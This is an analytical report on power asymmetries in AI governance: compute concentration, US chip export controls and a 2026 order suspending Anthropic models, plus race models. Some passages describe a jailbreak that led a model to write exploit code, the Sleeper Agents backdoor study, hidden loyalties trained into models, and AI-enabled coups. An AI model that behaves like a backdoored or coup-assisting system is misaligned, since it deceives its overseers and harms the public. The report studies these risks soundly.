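# Power Asymmetries in AI Governance and Whether Common Ground, Transparency and Restrained Regulation Reduce Them

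## The actors, the forms of power and the proposed remedies

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, company policies and institutions that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is made and used. Much of it is shaped by unequal power. A handful of companies train the most capable models, a few states have legal authority over those companies, and most other governments, businesses and individuals use the results on terms they did not set. To remedy this, researchers and officials have proposed that rival states look for shared interests, that developers reveal more about their models, and that governments regulate the firms while accepting limits on themselves. A remedy may make the inequality safer to live with without reducing it, and writers on the subject often confuse these two effects. For example, a treaty between the two leading states might prevent a disaster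 but leave every other state as dependent as before.

### Where the debate came from

The political scientist Ian Bremmer introduced the word "technopolar" in 2021. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, Bremmer (2021) argued that large technology companies had become geopolitical actors in their own right, whereas older descriptions of world order had counted only states as poles. Two years later he applied the idea to AI with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who by then led another AI developer, Inflection AI. In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) claimed that outside China a few companies controlled what AI models could do, who could access them and where, and that only those companies understood most of what they were making. They concluded that technology firms should join international summits and sign the agreements, with states keeping a final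 veto. Suleyman had a potential conflict of interest because he ran such a firm.

In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published in Just Security, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2023) drew a similar picture from the history of research. In 2014 universities and other academic institutions released most machine learning models. By 2022, he reported, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford University's AI Index. Over the two decades before he wrote, the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from about 20 percent to about 70 percent. In 2021 Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic AI research. The "tragedy" he describes is that the actors with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, while those who most want regulation have the least leverage.

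Neither account fully settles whether companies or states hold more power. Bremmer and Suleyman expected a few private businesses to determine AI's course for some years, whatever officials in Brussels or Washington did. Others thought this underestimated the state. Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*, a collection from the London policy institute Chatham House, pointed to US export controls that influence where firms build factories and to Indian authorities who regularly shut down internet access. Chesterman noted that Beijing had broken up its technology giants between 2020 and 2023, at a cost of trillions of dollars in share value. Bremmer (2025) later revised his view in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, describing a hybrid order in which corporate and state power fuse in America, the party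 directs the firms in China, and everyone else is caught between these two poles.

### The actors

Six kinds of actor matter most.

Frontier developers are firms that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A host state has legal authority over at least one of these firms. The United States and China are the main examples. A non-host state relies on models developed by firms under another state's authority. The term describes a country's relation to the models it uses, not its rank, so it can apply to a country with its own AI industry. France supports its own AI startups, for example, but a French ministry can still depend on an American model for part of its work.

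Non-host states are by far the larger group, and many have little part in making the rules. Chesterman's review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) reports that a United Nations advisory body looked at who belonged to the most prominent international efforts at AI governance, and found that the seven wealthy members of the G7 were in all of them and more than a hundred states were in none.

Chip and cloud suppliers provide compute, the processing capacity that developers need to train and run models. It comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Some companies both supply compute and develop models. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in New America's *Power and Governance in the Age of AI* (2024) that this overlap is self-reinforcing, because the push towards ever larger models raises demand for resources that only the largest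 firms can offer, which adds to their lead.

Evaluators test models or check developers' claims from outside the firm. Some are public bodies, like the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and some are private. They have technical skill but usually little power to compel anyone. The public includes users, workers whose jobs AI changes, and people who never use a model but are affected by decisions that others make with one.

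*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power in the age of AI, adds AI itself to the list of actors, alongside states, enterprises and people. The list without AI is more useful for judging remedies, because only people and organisations can sign an agreement, publish a safety report or answer to a court.

### Power as a relation, and three ways it can be unequal

In an influential 1957 definition, the American political scientist Robert Dahl described power as the extent to which one actor can get another to do something it would not otherwise have done. The sociology website Who Rules America presents this alongside Max Weber's older definition of power as the chance to realise one's will even against resistance. On either definition, an actor has power only over somebody and with respect to something.

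A power asymmetry is a lasting difference in what actors can do, know or order others to do, which lets one actor impose burdens that another can neither refuse nor impose in return. A startup whose chatbot beats its rivals for a month does not create an asymmetry, because its customers can leave and its rivals can catch up. An asymmetry does exist if the customers have built their business on the chatbot and have no substitute.

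An asymmetry of capability is a difference in what actors can do. Allison Stanger, who teaches politics at Middlebury College, gave a small example in the New America collection. For reasons of equity, she banned the paid version of ChatGPT from her courses, because it was more powerful than the free one and only some of her students could afford it.

An asymmetry of information is a difference in what actors know. For example, a patient might ask a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together. The company may have test results that show how often its model gets such questions wrong. The patient has only one fluent answer and no way to tell whether it is wrong.

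An asymmetry of authority is a difference in who can give orders that others must obey. For example, an employer can require its staff to use an AI assistant that logs their work, but the staff cannot order the employer to switch it off.

*The Digital Gorilla* divides power more finely into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. Economic and physical power mostly fall under capability here, epistemic power (control over data and knowledge) under information, and authoritative power under authority. Narrative power, the influence that media and platforms have over shared beliefs, does not fit neatly into any of the three. The coarser scheme is useful in practice because each asymmetry calls for a different kind of remedy. Publishing test results, for example, can help the patient but does nothing for a student who cannot pay.

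### One order, several relations

The three asymmetries need not favour the same party, as events in June 2026 show. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public model with safeguards that restricted its use for cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5, available to far fewer customers, was the same model with some of the safeguards lifted. On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic a letter suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the government's action the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

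The developer mostly had more information than the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards before release, in which the US government, the UK AISI and private firms took part. But the government had apparently learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the government gave only verbal evidence and put no specifics in its letter. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose in the dispute.

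Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it the same day. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the technopolar thesis, at least for a developer and its own host state. The state's authority prevailed, but officials still needed the company's engineers to deal with the problem they had raised. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after talks in which Anthropic pledged to address security risks and to work with the government on protocols for future models. Anthropic had not always given way. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that earlier in the year the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.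 The Pentagon responded by moving to designate it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

Customers abroad were weak in every relation. They could not build the model, did not know the evidence, and had no standing with either party to the dispute. An actor's position in one relation is a poor guide to its position in another, since the same company that had to obey Washington immediately could, by obeying, cut off users on other continents.

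### What the remedies mean

Actors with opposed interests have common ground when they all want to secure or avoid the same outcome and know that the others do too. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that Washington and Beijing both saw AI as a zero-sum contest, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If that were strictly true, there could be no common ground, because no outcome could be better for both sides than another. Anyone who proposes common ground therefore has to name an outcome that hurts both sides. Bremmer and Suleyman named the spread of powerful systems to criminals and lone attackers, and AI that escapes everyone's control. Stanger proposed building global regimes around points of common agreement, including with authoritarian states, while open societies deepened their cooperation with one another. Neither proposal requires the parties to be or become equals.

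Transparency matters for the second half of the definition, that each side knows what the other prefers. Transparency is any arrangement by which one actor learns what another has, does or plans. It includes disclosure, in which a developer publishes information or reports it to an authority; evaluation, in which someone examines a model or a firm's practices; and verification, in which someone checks another party's claims without relying on its word. Anthropic's statement about its safeguards was disclosure, and the UK AISI's attempts to break them were evaluation. It would have been verification if an outside body had confirmed with its own tests that other models could find the same software flaws.

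With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could study and block jailbreaks. The safety reason is real, but the requirement also lets Anthropic, the stronger party, learn more about its customers. This widens the information asymmetry between them even if it lowers the risk of misuse.

"Non-oppressive regulation" has no settled definition. This report uses it to mean rules that bind powerful actors, do not crush weaker ones, and keep the regulator's own power contestable. That power is contestable if those under the rules can learn the reasons for a decision, challenge it before someone other than the regulator, and get it reversed if it was wrong. This condition is closely related to the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, which is life under a power that its holder may use at will. The condition about weaker actors responds to Chesterman's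 concern that large companies call for regulation partly because friendly rules would raise their competitors' costs.

By this definition, the June order did well on the first condition and poorly on the others. It bound one of the most valuable private companies in the world within hours, but it also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and it came by private letter. Anthropic said that it supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute made the process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On the government's side, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended putting national security ahead of commercial interests, and publishing the details of a jailbreak may teach it to attackers. But the government could keep such details secret for some weeks and still allow review by a judge or an independent panel,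 which would have met much of the company's complaint.

### How to judge a remedy

A remedy can narrow a power asymmetry, limit its use, make it visible, or compensate those who lose by it. Suppose a country's hospitals run on a foreign company's model. If the country acquires its own model that is good enough for the work, the gap narrows because the hospitals can now refuse bad terms. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, also writing in the New America collection, proposes publicly funded AI models for this purpose. A law that requires the developer to give 90 days' notice before withdrawing the model limits how the developer can use its power. A duty to report the model's known error rates makes the gap visible. A fund that pays for the switch to another supplier compensates the hospitals. The last three remedies help the country but don't transfer power to it, because it remains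 as dependent as before. They may well still be worth having, and they may be all that a small state can get.

Evidence that a remedy works comes in three grades. The weakest is that a promise or rule exists. For example, seven leading developers made voluntary safety pledges in July 2023, which Bremmer and Suleyman welcomed but did not consider a substitute for binding law. Stronger evidence shows that someone's conduct changed. The strongest shows that the remedy reduced harm or dependence, which usually requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it.

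The June order produced evidence of the two lower grades, promises and changes in conduct. Anthropic made promises to the Commerce Department. Ghaffary and Eastland reported that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved. Evidence of the highest grade would require comparing the damage attackers did during those eighteen days with the damage they would otherwise have done, and nobody has published such a comparison.

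## Who controls chips, models and access, and how that control can harm others

The US government could cut off users worldwide from two models within hours because a few companies own most of the hardware behind advanced AI, and US law binds nearly all of them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that publishes the AI Index, reports that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of all AI compute and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

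China trails the United States in AI compute, but the size of the gap depends on what is counted. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States housed about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters (large groups of chips that work together) and China housed 15 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* used Epoch's data on chip owners to put China's share at about 11 percent, measured by the electricity the chips draw. Both figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent from foreign owners abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that renting could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. China can therefore use noticeably more compute than it owns, but only as long as the chips' owners and the governments that regulate them allow it.

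According to Epoch AI, AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, who rent much of what they use. These developers are still rich. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

The public bodies that monitor the AI industry are much smaller than its largest companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has $122 million for enforcement and has asked for $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026). Google spent about twelve times that $122 million on DeepMind alone in 2021. Another Commerce body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models. Government testers also rely on the companies they examine.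 In June, Anthropic promised them computing capacity and help from its technical staff, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Models are spread more evenly than chips. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough compute can download and run it. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Its late 2024 estimate, made with a different method, was about a year. The June dispute gives a more recent hint. Anthropic checked whether other models could find the software flaws that the jailbroken Fable 5 had found. At least one could, Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese developer known for open-weight models. But this was a single task, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that it was easy. The lag can also be longer than average for particular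 skills. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model.

Open weights matter for power because nobody can switch off a model that someone else has already downloaded. A hospital in Lyon that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would not have been affected on 12 June. But it would still have needed the machines, and most buyers depend on Nvidia and TSMC for the chips in them.

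### How a chokepoint becomes a weapon

Controlling most of the supply of something gives power over others only if they cannot easily get it elsewhere. If one country made most of the world's bicycles and threatened to stop exporting them, its customers would buy from other producers. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) when such a threat works. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. A state can use a hub to coerce others if it has legal authority over the hub and institutions able to use that authority, and if the others cannot quickly build an alternative.

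The state can then watch what passes through the hub (Farrell and Newman's "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (their "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging service banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

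AI hardware fits this description well. TSMC's factories are mostly in Taiwan, but US export rules apply to the chips they make because production depends on American designs, software and equipment. The United States has sometimes used this control to deny China the chips, and at other times has eased the controls or held off imposing them in return for something it needed.

### Chip controls on China

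The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and has since tightened the controls, loosened them and tightened them again. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports country by country and controlled some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and never enforced it. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusing licences to export certain chips to China and introduced case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that American buyers have enough of the product, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test it (Federal Register, 2026).

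Renting remained a way around the export controls. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated that exporters needed a licence for a chip meant for a Chinese company, even if the chip was going to Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could buy the chip for itself and rent access to it to customers in Shanghai.

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close much of this gap, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) sets out its terms. A supplier now needs a licence to send covered chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies from China, 21 other countries or Macau access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The threshold applies to linked data centres taken together. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. They must also find out who ultimately owns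 or controls their customers, so the rule makes them monitor customers for the US government as well as deny access.

Under the same rule, suppliers need licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. If a Malaysian firm and an exempt American firm built identical data centres in Johor, only the Malaysian firm's chips would need a licence. The rule may be a sensible answer to smuggling, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in countries that had no say in it. Singapore's government said it was studying the measure and talking to US officials, according to India TV's *China calls new US semiconductor restrictions 'economic coercion' ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*.

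China can retaliate by restricting critical minerals. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington had held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting those minerals. In November 2025, shortly after a trade truce, the United States had suspended for a year a rule that extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. China had suspended its restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony until November 2027, and the truce's rare-earth provisions expire on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*. After the November rule, Beijing threatened countermeasures. The two powers have some reason to hold back because each can hurt the other, but the five countries caught between them have far less leverage.

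It is hard to tell whether the controls achieve their aim. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that renting would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 percent. If that is roughly right, almost two-fifths of China's advanced compute would have bypassed the controls. The new rule will matter only if BIS enforces it. By July 2026 the bureau had not added a company to its export blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008. The controls also encourage China to do without American chips. On the day after the announcement, shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 percent because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips. A day's trading is weak evidence, but it fits Farrell and Newman's prediction that states that use a chokepoint teach others to avoid it.

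### The June 2026 order

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic extended export controls from chips to a running model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a prompt that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon's involvement was awkward because, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out, the company is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. An anonymous source cited in The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took part in talks with officials about the flaw. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone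 call.

Formally, Commerce's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use the two models. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

David Sacks, who had been the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said the jailbreak could turn Fable 5 into a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model when officials asked because it put its consumer product before safety. He described export controls as the last resort. Anthropic, which considered the flaws minor, replied that no developer could release anything if officials held the whole industry to that standard. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its own older and weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

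Later events support part of each account. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests, and says that it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. So the company could fix the flaw, as Sacks had demanded, but the classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. The fix does not show that the flaw was dangerous. The most detailed public evidence on that question is Anthropic's own comparison of models. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments, but when a member pressed him on whether BIS had done one, he said that this was the job of another body, CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, they thought highly of safeguards whose weakness another part of the Commerce Department had treated as an emergency.

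Commerce could impose the order quickly because it used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective at once. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to sign off. In the letter, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a list of countries that includes Russia and China, but it applied the order to every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that sending prompts to a model counts as an export.

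On 26 June Commerce eased the order, allowing more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. It dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In return, Anthropic pledged to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to joint research, and share its reports on misuse before publishing them. Some of this continued work the two sides were already doing, but the government still got more than it had by asking. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and few investors would ignore the risk that officials could block its product again.

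The threat remained after the order ended. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. In July, Kessler was asked what would make the next company take part, and answered that firms now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". The scheme is less voluntary if a company that refuses to join could lose its foreign customers.

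The government's power had limits too. Rozenshtein noted that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave officials their own reason to settle.

### The reaction abroad

Foreign governments learned of the order when everyone else did. Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reported that the European Commission said such measures must not discriminate against partners. Politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, joined calls for technological sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note the French AI and Digital Council published three days after the order, warned that cut-offs of foreign services were becoming normal. Aidan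 Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped Washington would never use this leverage. Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it stood to benefit from such alarm.

A less alarmed analysis published by IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, treats the order as a disputed safety measure that officials carried out with the wrong tool. On this account, the order covered foreigners because export control was the only tool available, and Americans lost the models as well. This is probably right about the motive, but a customer in Lyon depends on the model just as much whether Washington cuts off access on purpose or by accident. Everyone lost access at the same time, but American organisations regained Mythos 5 first, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners.

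The direct harm was probably modest, since the interruption lasted less than three weeks and Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Companies that had built the new models into their software had to find every call to them and redirect it, as the National Law Review advised. The order had a larger effect on expectations. A European hospital or bank now has to plan for a sudden cut-off, and the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* says that the order reinforced Europe's view of the United States as unreliable when Brussels was already trying to depend on it less.

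### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon had begun months earlier, over the company's limits on military use of its models. On 3 March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which let it keep Anthropic's products out of military contracts. The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It cited one agency where Claude, Anthropic's model, had declined to answer researchers' questions, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

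Two courts then reached different conclusions on much the same record. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California court applied a statute about sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the statute in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", so the appeals court did not require hostile intent. The appeals court also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements about AI safety, had prompted the order. The Pentagon had skipped a legally required procedure, which the court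 called a harmless error. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

If the Pentagon dislikes a supplier's terms, it can buy from someone else like any other customer, but it could also stop its contractors from using that supplier in their work for it. Under the appeals court's reading, it could do this to any American firm whose restrictions get in the way of what the military wants.

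Yet Anthropic held out for more than eight months in this dispute and settled the June one in eighteen days, most likely because the June order affected more of its business. The designation closed off military contracts, but Anthropic could still sell to everyone else, and Gold reported in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* that some federal offices found workarounds to keep using its models. The June order stopped all sales of its two best products. A host state's power over a firm therefore depends a good deal on which measure it uses. A non-host state has fewer to choose from. If a French ministry had disliked the same contract terms, it could have cancelled its contract and perhaps regulated Anthropic's sales in Europe, but it could not have restricted the company's business in America.

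### Power that no longer needs other people

In both disputes the stronger party still needed people who could refuse. Commerce needed Anthropic's engineers to repair the safeguards, and the Pentagon needed a supplier willing to accept its terms. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that the need for other people's cooperation has long protected societies against seizures of power, and that AI could remove that need. Coup leaders need soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the country afterwards. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow, and the coup collapsed. AI-controlled drones would refuse such an order only if someone had designed them to.

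Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could insist on military AI that obeys him personally, regardless of the law. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could train a hidden loyalty into models that the government later buys. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

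There is evidence for some parts of this. Anthropic keeps Mythos 5 for selected partners, a mild and publicly announced form of exclusive access. Hidden behaviour is possible, at least in the laboratory. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. There is also good evidence that staff can still refuse. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew it. But the central step, in which AI replaces the soldiers and officials whom a usurper would otherwise have to persuade, is still only theoretical.

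There are good reasons to doubt that a small group could use AI to seize power. Factories would have to build drones and robots in large numbers, and others would probably notice. Courts, opposition parties and rival agencies would have their own AI. As long as the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading models, no small group has capabilities that others cannot soon match. Davidson and his co-authors expect that AI which speeds up AI research could open a much wider gap, so the risk depends heavily on how far one developer can pull ahead.

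The dispute over military contracts bears on the proposals of Davidson and his co-authors, who want developers to build models that refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. The appeals court has accepted a model's possible refusal as a reason to exclude its maker, which encourages companies that want military business to build models that refuse less. The Pentagon's worry is serious, since nobody elected Anthropic to decide which operations go ahead. But leaving the decision to commanders alone would remove the safeguard against coups. A better answer would be a statute listing the few orders every military model must refuse, so that neither the company nor the commander decides.

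*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, raises a similar worry that doesn't depend on anyone plotting. It argues that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. A government that relies on income tax does badly if its citizens are sick, badly educated or on strike. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it could neglect its citizens with much less harm to itself. The process could also reinforce itself, because companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to shape the laws that protect workers. All this could happen if each firm and ministry just kept replacing people wherever AI was cheaper or better.

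States that depend on oil revenue are a partial parallel. Their rulers often tax citizens little and give them little representation in return. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the rulers' dependence on taxpayers that helped create them.

The main objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would keep their votes, property and legal rights even if nobody needed their labour. Pensioners lend this some support, since most no longer work and governments still spend heavily on them. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that votes and property protect people only as far as institutions enforce them, and that the incentive to enforce them would weaken. Pensioners do not settle the question, because they live among relatives and former colleagues who still work, pay taxes and expect to retire themselves, and no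 country has yet had to look after a whole population whose work it did not need.

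## How a lead or a lag changes the risks rivals take

Davidson and his co-authors feared that a developer far ahead of its rivals could help a small group seize power. A long lead might also help, because a company that is well ahead can spend time on safety and still finish first. Researchers who study AI races disagree about whether the world is safer with one clear leader or with several developers close together. Much of the disagreement comes from two theories, one about how competitors trade safety for speed and the other about why a state that expects a rival to overtake it might attack before that happens.

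Developers seem to face a trade-off between safety and speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) models the trade-off between safety and speed. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

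A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is the team's enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a capability gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth just under s − Δ. Overtaking pays only if

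s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety at min(1, Δ/e). Because the leader wins, the chance of disaster is one minus its safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it.

If making the AI completely safe takes 15 months longer than taking no precautions, and the leader is three months ahead, then Δ = 3/15 = 0.2. When enmity is 1, the leader can spend only its three months on safety, a fifth of what it needs. When enmity is 0.5, it can spend six months. The laggard could still win by spending slightly less than three months on safety, but at a risk of just over 80 percent. It does no better that way than by letting the leader win with a risk of 60 percent.

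| Gap (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

In this model, less enmity and a larger lead both lower the risk of disaster. With enmity at 0.5, extending the lead from three months to six cuts the chance of disaster from 60 percent to 20 percent.

The size of a lead matters only relative to how long safety work takes. A three-month lead is ample if full safety takes three months, but covers very little of the work if it takes five years. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones, but nobody knows how much safety work the leaders would need to do, so the estimate alone cannot show whether they have enough time for it.

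Extra teams raise the risk of disaster because they tend to shrink the gap between first and second place. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and average the risk over all possible races. If μ and enmity are both 1 and every team's capability is public, their formula puts the average chance of disaster at 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

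### How information can raise the danger

In the same model, teams can be more dangerous when they know more about each other. With two teams, enmity 1 and μ set at 2, one team's advantage in capability can be up to twice what a team gains by abandoning safety. If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose complete safety and there is no disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33 percent. If each team knows both capabilities, it is 42 percent.

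A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has to plan for the average race, where the rival is unlikely to be close enough for a small cut in safety to decide the result. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut safety, so the winner is dangerous only when both teams are weak. If capabilities are public, the race is dangerous whenever the teams are close, even if both are strong.

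Secrecy is not always safer. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if the teams know nothing, 78 percent if each knows only its own capability, and 67 percent if both know everything. Complete ignorance is still safest, but it is no longer realistic. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers were close to it because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but developers now test their own models constantly. The choice is now between private and public knowledge, and which is safer depends on how hostile the rivals are and how much their capabilities differ. The result concerns only knowledge of capability, so it gives developers no reason to hide how careful they are.

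### Why a laggard might attack first

Rivals could reduce enmity by agreeing to share the winnings. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to the race model, under which every firm promises to give part of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. Firms then mind losing less because the winner keeps less of the profit. Suppose enmity is 1, the gap is 0.2, and both firms pledge half their winnings to causes they value slightly less than their own profit (they find the donation a fifth as bad as a disaster). Enmity effectively falls to about 0.56, and the chance of disaster drops from 80 to 64 percent. Bova and colleagues find that firms would often gain by joining, and more often when the race is more dangerous.

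The scheme works only if the winner keeps its promise, and a firm that had just built the most powerful AI in the world might be able to obstruct any court that tried to enforce that promise. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, and states face it all the time because no court can reliably enforce agreements between them.

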